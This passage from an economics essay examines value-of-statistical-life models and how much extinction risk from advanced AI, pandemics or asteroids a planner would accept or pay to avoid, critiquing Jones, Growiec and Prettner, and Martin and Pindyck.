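The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Because the catastrophe comes after ten years, Jones counts only 30 years of remaining life, worth about 120 times annual consumption after discounting. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. A linear approximation gives 40%, because it ignores that each further cut in consumption lowers utility more than the last. Halving either the risk or the value of life lowers optimal spending to 8.3%.

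Across 10 million simulations, the best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in a third, where the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, the best amount falls to zero if the initial risk is cut to 0.1%, or if either the removable share or the effectiveness of spending is five times smaller. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. He later told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

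However, the baseline answer is inconsistent with the VSL it starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of consumption. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only 0.4 years of consumption if a life is worth 120. The person therefore pays about four times what the added safety is worth. The mismatch appears to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the utility of the whole decade's consumption as if it were one year's.

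Multiplying the decade's utility by ten corrects this, and with the baseline inputs the optimal spending is then zero. Spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the optimal amount is about 8% of GDP a year. In a survey Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those figures still has a case for very large spending. The claim that a 1% risk is enough holds only if the money can be spent more effectively or if future generations are given some weight.

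### What governments pay to prevent extinction

In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) calls the paper's central conclusion "incontrovertible" but doubts that the VSL predicts what governments would pay. Ordinary safety spending mostly protects the people who pay for it. A country that prevents extinction also protects every other country, which gives the others a reason to let it pay.

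Chevalier uses spending on asteroid defence to infer the value that the US government places on a life. NASA began serious work on deflection in 2015, and its DART mission changed the path of an asteroid in 2022. Chevalier puts the annual risk of an impact fatal to all or a substantial part of the United States at 2.4 in a million and guesses that the programme has permanently halved it. Over ten years, that reduces the risk to each of 340 million people by 1.2 in 100,000, preventing about 4,100 expected deaths at a cost generously estimated at $3 billion. The implied value of an American life is about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life with 30 years left.

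The figure is rough. About two fifths of the risk comes from asteroids large enough to destroy a city but not a country, and leaving them out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. If the programme had removed a tenth of the original risk instead of half, the value would be about $3.7 million. Both values are still well below the official VSL.

Chevalier suggests that spending on asteroid defence may be low because people really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or because voters have trouble judging very small probabilities and so put little pressure on politicians. Public indifference is a poor explanation, since only 9% of American adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Free-riding could also keep spending low even if every citizen had the utility gap in Jones's model. Asteroid budgets are therefore weak evidence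 for a smaller life constant, but good evidence that calculating a spending level from the VSL is not enough to make governments adopt it.

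## Computing the largest risk worth taking for higher consumption

After setting the life constant to match the VSL, a modeller can calculate the largest risk worth taking for a given rise in consumption. Jones (2024) does this for advanced AI in *The AI Dilemma*, the published version of his 2023 working paper. He supposes that AI could greatly speed up economic growth but could also kill everyone. In his first model, society decides how long to run the AI. In his second, it either adopts the AI permanently or never adopts it.

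### How long to run a dangerous technology

Suppose that consumption per person grows at rate g while the AI runs, and that the hazard rate of extinction is h. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀ × e^(gT), and the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−hT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which consumption stays at its new level for ever. With death at zero, expected welfare is

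e^(−hT) × N × u(c₀ × e^(gT)) / ρ.

Running the AI for one more year adds a probability h of losing u(c), so the expected loss is h × u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/h.

Jones writes δ for the hazard rate, so the rule in his paper is v(c) = g/δ. The planner keeps the AI on until the value of a life-year, measured in years of consumption, rises to the ratio of the growth rate to the hazard rate.

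Jones assumes growth of 10% a year and tries extinction risks of 1% and 2% a year, values he calls "completely made up". At 1% the ratio is 10. A life-year is worth 6 years of consumption today, so the AI should run until that figure reaches 10. How much richer people must become first depends on the curvature:

| Curvature, γ | v(c), with today's c = 1 | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of running | Total risk of extinction |
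|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a 55-fold rise in consumption. For comparison, US GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At γ = 2, the value of a year of life rises much faster as people get richer, so the planner stops taking the risk after less than five years.

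At a risk of 2% a year, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never turns the AI on at any of these curvatures. The planner runs it only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or 1.7%. Jones concludes that the log-utility answer is very sensitive to the risk, since doubling the risk cuts the running time from 40 years to zero. The running time falls gradually, though, and at 1.5% a year the log-utility planner still runs the AI for just under seven years, at a total risk of 9.5%.

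The totals in the table are the best amounts of risk to take when the planner can stop at any time. The largest amounts worth taking are higher. If the only choices were to run the AI for 94 years or not at all, the log-utility planner would run it, accepting a total risk of 61%.

Jones also points out that rich and poor people would disagree about the AI. At γ = 2, a life-year is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone at half the average and 13 years to someone at twice the average. The poorer person would turn the AI on even at a 2% yearly risk, while the richer one would refuse at 1%, a conflict that a model with identical people leaves out.

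The rule needs care when γ is below 1. If the life constant is positive, v(c) then falls as consumption rises, so the case for stopping weakens the longer the AI runs. At γ = 0.5, v(c) starts at 6 and falls towards 2. If the ratio of growth to risk is 5, running the AI isn't worth the risk in the first year but is in later years, and the worst time to stop is when v(c) = 5.

### Ordinary growth and the option of waiting

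In Jones's first model, consumption grows only while the AI is running, which overstates the benefit of running it. In a forum post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden (2024) lets consumption grow at 2% a year whenever the AI is off and spreads the risk over the years it is on. With utility very close to logarithmic (γ = 1.01), the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. In some other cases, the planner no longer turns the AI on.

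For log utility, the new stopping rule has a simple form. If g₀ is the ordinary growth rate, the planner stops when

v(c) = (g − g₀)/h − g₀/ρ.

The first term counts only the growth that the AI adds. The second appears because extinction also destroys the ordinary growth that people would have enjoyed later. With the earlier rates of 10% and 1%, ordinary growth of 2% and a discount rate of 5%, the planner stops when v(c) reaches 7.6 instead of 10, which takes 16 years instead of 40. At γ = 2, the planner never runs the AI if the discount rate is below 7%, whereas in Jones's calculation it runs for 4.5 years. Houlden finds smaller changes when the AI brings growth of 30% a year, because people who are already much richer gain little from another 2%.

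He next considers delaying the AI while researchers make it safer. He assumes 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, which a six-month pause lowers to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises discounted welfare by up to 3.27%, but only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. Otherwise it lowers welfare, in some cases by around 0.4%, because people wait longer for the growth.

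Houlden also lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the risk falling exponentially during the pause. In his original results, the optimal pauses were 5 and 13 years in favourable cases, which bring the yearly risk down to 0.6% and 0.27% respectively, and zero in others. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction because his code had settled on local optima and missed better choices. Pausing is optimal in more cases with the corrected code, but he left the old table in place, so its pause lengths of zero are unreliable.

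A long pause can raise welfare even at higher curvature. For example, with γ = 2, a discount rate of 5%, and a risk that falls at 20% a year during the pause, discounted welfare is 125.7 without the AI, 129.5 if the AI starts at once and runs for the best length of time, and 130.3 if it starts after ten years. Most of the benefit comes from having the AI at all, and waiting a decade adds a little more.

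### The cutoff for a one-time risk

Jones's second model avoids the need to guess a yearly risk. Adopting the AI raises growth permanently but carries a single, immediate probability δ of killing everyone. Let U₀ be discounted welfare without the AI and U₁ discounted welfare with it, if people survive. Adoption is worthwhile when (1 − δ) × U₁ > U₀, so the risk cutoff is

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

To calculate the two welfare totals, Jones lets consumption grow at a constant rate g. With γ above 1 and today's consumption set to 1, welfare per person now alive is

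U(g) = ū/r − 1 / [(γ − 1) × (r + (γ − 1) × g)],

where r is the rate of time preference plus the mortality rate minus the birth rate. Jones sets r at 2% and growth without the AI at 2%. At γ = 2, welfare is then 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without the AI and 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7 with growth of 10%. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

This ratio, 1 − U₀/U₁, gives the correct cutoff only when death has a utility of zero. If death has utility D, the cutoff is (U₁ − U₀)/(U₁ − D), as in the earlier single-period gamble. Adding 100 to the utility of every outcome makes the totals 425 and 441.7 and death 100. The full formula still gives 4.9%, but the ratio gives 3.8%. If the modeller instead leaves out the life constant and keeps death at zero, welfare is −25 without the AI and −8.3 with it, and the ratio gives a cutoff of −200%. A negative cutoff for a change that makes survivors better off indicates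 that living has a lower utility than death in the model.

With mortality unchanged, Jones obtains these cutoffs:

| Curvature, γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The right-hand column represents a singularity, a runaway acceleration of growth that Jones models as infinite consumption. At γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff by only about two percentage points. The cutoffs are much higher if the AI also makes people live longer.

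### Why infinite consumption is worth so little

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling at ū, and today's consumption already puts people close to it. The simplest case has no growth without the AI. Today's flow utility is then v, the value of a life-year at present consumption, and infinite consumption raises it to v + 1/(γ − 1). The cutoff is therefore

δ* = 1 − v / [v + 1/(γ − 1)] = 1 / [1 + (γ − 1) × v].

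With v at 6, the largest risk worth taking is 1/7 for γ = 2 and 1/13 for γ = 3. At γ = 2, flow utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, which is half of the possible gain. This is why doubling alone was worth a 7.7% risk of death in the earlier example.

Ordinary growth lowers the cap further because it would carry people towards the ceiling anyway. In Jones's formula, the cap is divided by 1 + (γ − 1) × g₀/r. With his values of 2% for both g₀ and r, that halves the cap at γ = 2 and cuts it to a third at γ = 3, which gives the 7.1% and 2.6% in his results. The cap also depends on how highly people value a year of life:

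| Value of a life-year today, v | γ = 2, no other growth | γ = 2, growth of 2% | γ = 3, no other growth | γ = 3, growth of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 12.5% | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 14.3% | 7.1% | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.6% |

The range of v from 3 to 10 matches the spread of VSL estimates that Martin and Pindyck report. The cap varies by a factor of nearly three across this range. Even at v = 3, the planner would refuse infinite consumption if the risk exceeded one in four.

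Log utility has no ceiling, so the cap on acceptable risk disappears. Jones shows that for γ at or below 1, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. He finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses γ above 1. His 93.4% cutoff for γ = 1.01 also requires consumption to be literally infinite. At that curvature, flow utility is 6 today and its ceiling is 106, but getting halfway from 6 to 106 would take about 10³⁰ times today's consumption. The 35% cutoff for 10% growth is a better guide to what near-log utility implies for an economy that could exist.

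The cap assumes that the ceiling ū stays the same when the economy changes. Houlden reports Trammell's objection that the ceiling reflects the products people can buy, so new products could raise it. Someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine. In the case with γ = 2 and no other growth, an AI whose inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 would raise the cap from 14% to 25%. The VSL can't be used to estimate how far the ceiling could rise, because it is based on people's choices among the products of their own time.

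In the blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), harsimony asks what would happen if a society applied these cutoffs at several turning points. If it accepts the largest worthwhile risk each time, it survives the first gamble with probability U₀/U₁ and the second with probability U₁/U₂, so it survives both with probability U₀/U₂. At γ = 2, with v at 6 and no other growth, each success makes people richer and more cautious, and the chance of surviving any number of gambles for higher consumption is at least 6/7. With log utility, the same policy can push the chance of survival towards zero, because there is always a higher level of utility to gamble for.

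### Growiec and Prettner's lower cutoffs

Growiec and Prettner start from the same baseline as Jones, except that their utility function reaches zero at subsistence, so they keep consumption above that level. For AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, with a discount rate of 3%, they report a cutoff risk of 45% under log utility. At γ = 1.5, their preferred value, the cutoff is 0.28%, though this is misprinted in one passage as 0.0028%. At γ = 0.7, the planner would build the AI at any risk below 100%.

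Most of the difference from Jones comes from the very low subsistence level that their results imply. Keeping their growth and discount rates but setting the value of a life-year at 6 changes the cutoffs as follows:

| Curvature, γ | Value of a life-year implied by their results | Cutoff they report | Cutoff if a life-year is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
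| 2 | 47,000 | 0.00115% | 7.8% |

With log utility, the subsistence level hardly matters, because dividing it by a hundred adds only 4.6 to the value of a life-year. With higher curvature, the result depends on it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid such AI unless it were almost completely safe, but with Jones's calibration, the same planner would accept a risk of about one in six at γ = 1.5.

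Growiec and Prettner's results also show that patience can raise or lower the risk a planner will accept. For log utility and growth of 30%, the planner accepts an 88% risk at a discount rate of 0.2% but only 34% at a rate of 5%. They explain that a patient planner cares more about future riches. But for γ = 1.5, the cutoff is lower at the low rate (0.08%) than at the high one (0.28%). When utility has a ceiling, ordinary growth eventually brings people almost as close to it as the AI would, so a patient planner has less reason to take the risk.

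Unlike Jones, they also consider extinction that comes years after the AI takes control. In their baseline, a planner who knew that everyone would die on a certain date would still build the AI if that date were at least 196 years away. With log utility, the minimum is 42 years. The planner accepts certain extinction because discounting shrinks the loss of distant years, while the faster growth begins at once. The minimum also depends on the life constant. At γ = 1.5, setting the value of a life-year at 6 lowers it from 196 years to 63.

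Whether experts' forecasts can be compared with these cutoffs depends on what the forecasts are conditional on. Growiec and Prettner split the probability of doom into four parts: that the AI arrives, that it takes control, that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and that it goes wrong later in a way nobody can correct. Putting each part at 50% gives a 19% probability of doom, but this rises to 75% if the AI arrives and takes control. The 75% is the figure to compare with the cutoff when deciding whether to build AI that will take control, because the 19% includes futures in which the AI never arrives or never takes control.

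### What the planner would pay for safety

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up, every year for ever, to remove the risk entirely. They do this only for log utility. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the results are:

| Risk removed | Share of consumption given up each year |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of extinction after 50 years | 93.9% |
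| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| 1% chance of immediate extinction, plus a 1% chance after 50 years | 25% |

The share is at least 12% for the smallest of these risks, at every growth and discount rate they try. They compare this with an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and call the underinvestment "colossal". Spending has risen since then but is still far below a tenth of world consumption.

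The shares look less extreme after accounting for growth. At 30% a year, people who gave up seven eighths of their consumption would be back at today's level in about seven years and far above it soon afterwards, so the planner is mostly giving up future gains. But Jones's 15.8% of GDP for a decade has to come out of ordinary incomes before any boom, so the two figures do not measure the same sacrifice.

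Growiec and Prettner say that at higher curvature the planner would give up almost everything, but this again depends on the scale. At γ = 2, removing a 1% chance of immediate extinction is worth 99.98% of consumption with their subsistence level, and 43% if a life-year is worth 6. Both shares are large, but only the first would leave people with almost nothing in the early years.

Growiec and Prettner warn that a single parameter in their model, γ, describes both how much people want to smooth consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept. The warning applies equally to Jones's model. Economists estimate γ partly from saving decisions, which need not reflect attitudes to extinction at all. Growiec and Prettner suggest using Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, a more general form of utility with a separate parameter for each attitude. Until someone does, the drop in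 Jones's cutoff from 35% near log utility to 4.9% at γ = 2 rests partly on evidence about how people spread their spending over time.

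## Testing whether the worth of being alive is separate from consumption

The standard model uses the same life constant, ū, at every income, so it treats being alive as having a fixed value that is added to the value of consumption.

Economists can test whether the worth of being alive is separate from consumption by looking at how the utility gap between living and dying changes as people get richer. In the constant model, the utility of being dead stays fixed, and extra consumption widens the gap by exactly the utility it adds in gambles over money alone. This separability between life and consumption differs from additive separability over time, which concerns how the years of a life combine.

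Once a modeller has fitted ū to the VSL at the US average, the model predicts what everyone else would pay for safety. These are its predictions for the value of a life-year, in years of the person's own consumption:

| Consumption (US average = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 0.25 | 4.6 | 0.75 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 69 | 650 |

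### People far below the average

The values are negative for people who consume less than the break-even level, which is about $5,700 a year at γ = 2 and $11,100 at γ = 3. The World Bank classes a country as low or lower-middle income if its income per person is at most $4,515. In the model at γ = 2, the average life in all of these countries is worse than death. Adjusting for lower prices in poor countries puts some people above break-even, but a great many remain below it.

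The model gives implausible values for life before consumption falls that far. Jones repeats Rosen's point that a year of life should be worth at least one year's consumption, because anyone would give up their consumption to have their consumption. At γ = 2, the value of a life-year drops below one year's consumption at 2/7 of the US average, or $11,400. This is also the level below which Rosen's group of people living off their wealth would gain from a shared risk of death. At γ = 3, it is 48% of the average, or about $19,200.

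People with such incomes do pay for safety. *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2018), an analysis of survey evidence, finds that the VSL rises roughly in proportion to income in countries where income per person is below $3,212. The constant model at γ = 2 predicts a negative VSL at those incomes.

A modeller could refit the constant to local evidence. But if a person who consumes a tenth of the US average also values a life-year at six years of their consumption, ū has to be 70 at γ = 2 instead of 7. If the constant changes tenfold between countries, it doesn't represent a good of fixed size. This problem matters less in a model of average Americans, unless the catastrophe leaves survivors very poor.

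### People far above the average

At γ = 2, a tenfold rise in consumption raises the value of a life-year from 6 to 69 times annual consumption. Since annual consumption is itself ten times larger, the VSL rises 115-fold. Someone who consumes $400,000 a year and has 40 years to live would have a VSL of $1.1 billion and would pay about $11,000 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The average American in the same model would pay $96.

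Wage studies include few people this rich, so the prediction is almost untested. Models of fast growth still depend on it, because consumption growing at 10% a year rises tenfold in 23 years. At γ = 2, Jones's planner stops the AI after 4.5 years only because the value of a life-year increases so quickly.

### Martin and Pindyck's fixed multiple

Martin and Pindyck (2021) do not use the constant. They assume that the VSL is always the same multiple s of a person's wealth, and they derive the utility of being dead that this implies.

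Let u(w) be plain CRRA utility, w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and D(w) the utility of being dead and leaving wealth w. At a low risk of death the VSL is (u − D)/u′. Setting this equal to s × w gives

D(w) = u(w) − s × w × u′(w) = [1 + s(γ − 1)] × w^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

The factor in square brackets can go inside the power, which turns the expression into the utility of living with less wealth:

D(w) = u(ωw), where ω = [1 + s(γ − 1)]^(1/(1−γ)).

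A death is therefore as bad as a fall in the person's wealth or consumption to a fraction ω of its previous level. With s = 7, ω is 1/8 at γ = 2, 0.26 at γ = 3 and 0.36 at γ = 4. Martin and Pindyck, who write ε for ω, give 0.27 and 0.42 for the last two, but these values do not match their formula.

This share equals the break-even level of the constant model. Fitting the constant model to the same VSL at today's average consumption means setting ū = s + 1/(γ − 1). Break-even consumption in that model is [(γ − 1) × ū]^(1/(1−γ)), and substituting for ū gives [1 + s(γ − 1)]^(1/(1−γ)) again. At today's average the two models agree about how bad death is. They part ways at every other income, as the case of γ = 2 and s = 6 shows:

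| Own consumption | Utility gap, constant model | Utility gap, fixed multiple | Consumption as good as death, constant model | Consumption as good as death, fixed multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 24 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 1.43 |

The fixed multiple solves the problem for poor people, since no one is below a seventh of their own consumption, but it creates a different one for the rich. Martin and Pindyck write that a wealthier person has more utility to lose by dying, but in their formula the utility lost is s × w^(1−γ), which shrinks as wealth grows when γ is above 1. The VSL still rises in dollars because the utility of an extra dollar shrinks even faster. Dying at ten times today's average consumption is as good as living at 1.43 times the average, so in the model, growing ten times richer and then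 dying is better than staying alive at today's level.

Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that tying the loss from death to a person's wealth would be a problem when comparing people or countries. They avoid it by giving everyone the same consumption. But consumption in their model also grows over time, so the same problem arises when comparing people in earlier, poorer years with people in later, richer ones.

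### What growth does under a fixed multiple

Jones does not try the fixed multiple in his model of how long to run a dangerous AI, but the calculation is short. His planner runs the AI until the value of a life-year reaches g/h, the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk of extinction. A fixed multiple holds the value of a life-year at s, so the planner should continue while

h × s < g.

Consumption does not appear in this condition, so if running the AI is worthwhile today, it is worthwhile at every later income. With s = 6, growth of 10% and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the left side is 6% and the planner never stops. Raising the risk to 2% doubles the left side to 12%, and the planner never starts. The threshold is a risk of 1.7% a year, the same risk at which Jones's planner declines to start.

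A planner who never stops running the AI makes extinction certain, after an average of 100 years. If those who die receive the utility D of the consumption they had reached, then at γ = 2 this plan has an expected utility of −7h/(h + g), or −0.64, compared with −1 for never running the AI. In the model, eventual extinction is therefore better than today's consumption for ever.

Plain CRRA utility with γ = 5/6 and no constant also holds the value of a life-year at 6 times annual consumption, while keeping utility at death at zero and giving no value to anything afterwards. The condition for continuing to run the AI is the same, and each additional year raises expected utility, yet a planner who never stopped would end with nothing. The refusal to stop therefore comes from the fixed multiple, and Martin and Pindyck's treatment of the dead only makes the result easier to accept.

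For a single gamble, the answer depends on whether people die before or after they get richer. In the earlier choice of doubling consumption at some risk of death, with γ = 2 and s = 6, both models give a cutoff of 7.7% if people die before their wealth doubles. If they die afterward, the fixed multiple raises the cutoff to 16.7%. If consumption becomes infinite instead of doubling, the cutoff under the fixed multiple is 1/7 when people die before the gain, but the planner accepts any risk when they die after it. Anyone who uses the fixed-multiple formula for a catastrophe therefore has to specify how wealthy people are when they die.

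### What people would pay to prevent pandemics

Martin and Pindyck built their model for pandemics, which kill people but may leave the survivors about as rich as before. The 1918–1919 influenza killed 4 to 5% of the populations of Europe and the United States but had little effect on survivors' consumption. The model also includes sharp economic contractions, which permanently lower everyone's consumption but kill nobody. Both kinds of catastrophe occur at random times with random severity. Willingness to pay is the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to remove a threat.

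| Input | Lower-risk case | Higher-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics per year | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Average share of people killed | 4% | 4% |
| Contractions per year | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Average fall in consumption | 12% | 5% |

In both cases, γ is 3, s is 7, the discount rate is 5%, consumption grows 2% a year, and population grows 1% a year. The lower pandemic risk roughly matches that of the past century and implies a 14% chance, over 20 years, of a pandemic that kills at least 4% of the population. The higher risk reflects epidemiologists' warnings from before COVID-19 that pandemics have become more likely.

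Society would pay about 10% of consumption to end pandemics in the lower-risk case and 18% in the higher-risk case. To end contractions it would pay 23% and 31%. Martin and Pindyck put the value of avoiding pandemics in the United States in 2018 at around $1 trillion a year, a cautious estimate that ignores contractions. The total budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion. Willingness to pay is an upper limit on what to spend, and they cite studies finding that far smaller sums would greatly reduce the risk.

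The result depends heavily on the VSL. Lowering s from 7 to 3 roughly halves the willingness to pay to avoid pandemics, which is between 4% and 9% when s is 2 or 3. The model also counts each death as a permanent loss, since the people who died would have had descendants. This matters little here, because after discounting, the years beyond the first 40 after a death carry only about a seventh of the weight.

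Martin and Pindyck emphasise that each threat raises the willingness to pay to remove the other. They call this the effect of background risk, and it accounts for at least a third of the value of preventing pandemics. It turns out to depend on the fixed multiple. Putting a constant of 7.5, which fits the same VSL, into their lower-risk case changes the results as follows:

| Willingness to pay | Fixed multiple | Constant |
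|---|---|---|
| To end pandemics, if there are no contractions | 6% | 20% |
| To end pandemics, if there are contractions | 10% | 14% |
| To end contractions, if there are no pandemics | 21% | 21% |
| To end contractions, if there are pandemics | 23% | 21% |

With a constant, the threat of contractions lowers what people would pay to end pandemics, because contractions make people poorer and so less willing to give up consumption for safety. Under the fixed multiple, a contraction increases the utility lost with each later death, which tends to raise what people would pay. The pandemic threat also adds to the value of preventing contractions under the fixed multiple, because a fall in consumption harms the dead as well. Both versions support the conclusion that society should pay a lot to avoid pandemics, but they don't both support the claim about background risk.

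### How the VSL rises with income

Data can help to choose between the models, because they predict different income elasticities of the VSL. This elasticity is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. The fixed multiple makes it exactly 1. In the constant model, 1% more consumption raises the utility of living by 1/v(c) percent and lowers the utility of another dollar by γ percent, so the elasticity is

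γ + 1/v(c).

At today's US average this is 1.17 for log utility, 2.17 for γ = 2 and 3.17 for γ = 3.

In *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, Kaplow (2005) pointed out the conflict with the evidence. Studies of financial markets put γ above 1 and often much higher, which implies an income elasticity at least as high, but estimates of the elasticity from labour and product markets were only 0.5 to 0.6. Kaplow added that even a γ below 1 is hard to reconcile with these estimates. For instance, plain CRRA utility with γ below 1 always gives an elasticity of 1, and a constant model with a life-year worth 6 gives 0.55 only if γ is about 0.4.

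Newer estimates have narrowed the conflict, though mostly outside the United States. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) estimates the income elasticity at 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and just above 1 in other countries. The 2018 analysis of surveys found about 0.55 in richer countries and 1 in poorer ones.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development combined 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries. *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, a chapter of its 2025 report on mortality risk, reports an elasticity of 1.1 (confidence interval 0.67 to 1.55) with no other variables and 1.0 after controlling for each study's method and age. A companion chapter, *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, advises governments to use 1 both across countries and over time, and suggests sensitivity tests with 0.5 among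 high-income countries and 1.5 among the rest.

These figures fit the fixed multiple, and they fit the constant model with log utility nearly as well. They are hard to reconcile with the constant model when γ = 2. But most of the variation in the data is between countries, whereas a growth model depends on how the VSL changes as one society gets richer. The evidence on that is limited. When the OECD used only changes within countries, the confidence interval ran from −1.5 to 4.8.

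The few studies that follow one population over time give different estimates of the income elasticity. US wages from 1940 to 1980 imply 1.5 to 2.0, and Chinese surveys from 2005 and 2016 imply 3. People may have become more concerned about safety over those years, which would exaggerate the effect of income. Wage data from Taiwan gave 2 to 5 at first, but only 0.65 to 0.91 after the researchers accounted for workers choosing their own mix of pay and danger. Two Czech surveys five years apart gave 0.77.

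Jones's stopping rule needs only v(c), so a modeller can put the elasticity into it directly and leave γ out. If the elasticity is a constant e, the value of a life-year is 6 × c^(e−1). With growth of 10% and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the planner stops when this reaches 10:

| Income elasticity of the VSL | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of running | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
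| 1 or less | never stops | no limit | approaches 100% |
| 1.2 | 12.9 times today's | 26 | 23% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.7 times | 5 | 5% |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 3 | 3% |

With the elasticities that governments use in sensitivity tests, the results range from a ten-year run to no limit. Jones's cautious results at γ = 2 and 3 require the VSL to rise faster with income than most studies find. The table extrapolates from estimates at ordinary incomes to incomes nobody has had, so it does not show that the reckless answers are right.

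### Bequests and other things people value after death

Both the constant and the zero at death assume that a person's wealth makes no difference once they are dead. But people leave money to their children and to causes, and buy life insurance. Martin and Pindyck cite bequests and government redistribution after a death as reasons to let the utility of being dead depend on wealth. This utility represents how living people rank outcomes in which they have died, so it need not describe any experience of the dead. Living people may care a great deal about what happens to their families after they die.

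Bequests might seem to resolve Kaplow's conflict. Let θ be the utility of a dollar left behind as a multiple of the utility of a dollar while alive. At a low risk of death, the income elasticity of the VSL becomes

γ + (1 − θ)/v(c).

With γ = 2 and a life-year worth 6, the elasticity is 2.17 if the person doesn't care about what they leave behind (θ = 0). It falls only to 2 if a dollar is as useful to them dead as alive (θ = 1), and it reaches 1 only when θ = 7.

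That is the value implicit in the fixed multiple, although Martin and Pindyck state that an extra dollar is worth more to the living. The fixed multiple also reverses the "dead anyway" effect, in which a person's VSL rises with the danger they already face. At a 50% risk of death, the model without bequests gives a VSL of 12 times lifetime consumption, while the fixed multiple gives 1.5 times. This has little effect on their results for pandemics, which expose each person to a small risk, but it would distort a model of a catastrophe in which each person is likely to die.

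A parent with young children and no insurance can value a dollar more after death than while alive. But someone who could buy life insurance at a fair price would keep buying until a dollar was equally useful whether they lived or died, which makes θ equal to 1. Ordinary bequests therefore cannot reconcile a γ of 2 with an elasticity near 1. A modeller who keeps the constant has to give up either the evidence on how the VSL varies with income, which fits log utility, or the evidence from financial markets, which fits a γ of 2 or more.

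A worker who accepts a dangerous job expects their family to survive them, so the VSL measures the gap in utility between living and dying with surviving heirs. Extinction leaves no heirs, so it also removes the value of bequests. If leaving wealth to survivors is worth 1 unit of utility, on the scale where the measured gap is 6, the gap between living and extinction is 7. The largest risk of extinction worth taking to double consumption then falls from 7.7% to 6.7%.

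## Testing whether a life's utility is the sum of its years

Models built on Yaari's formula assume additive separability over time, which means that lifetime utility is a sum of yearly terms, each unaffected by the other years. This implies an attitude to the length of life that many people would not share.

If a person has constant consumption and does not discount, living exactly 40 more years has a utility of 40 × u, where u is the utility of one year. An even chance of dying today or living 80 more years has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 80 × u, which is also 40 × u, so the person is indifferent between the two. Raising the curvature γ does not change this indifference, because curvature describes gambles over consumption, and consumption is the same in every year the person is alive.

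Bommier (2006), in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*, showed that the usual treatment of uncertain survival amounts to assuming risk neutrality with respect to length of life. An investor with the same attitude to money would be willing to stake a whole fortune on a fair coin toss. Bommier and Villeneuve (2008), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, note that John Broome called this neutrality "surely implausible" in 1993.

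Broome's complaint was about discounted years. At a discount rate of 2%, 40 years count as 27.5 and 80 years as 39.9, so the gamble is worth only 20 discounted years and the person prefers 40 years for certain. They prefer it only because the last 40 years of an 80-year life are heavily discounted, and they are still risk-neutral about the discounted total.

### The multiplicative model

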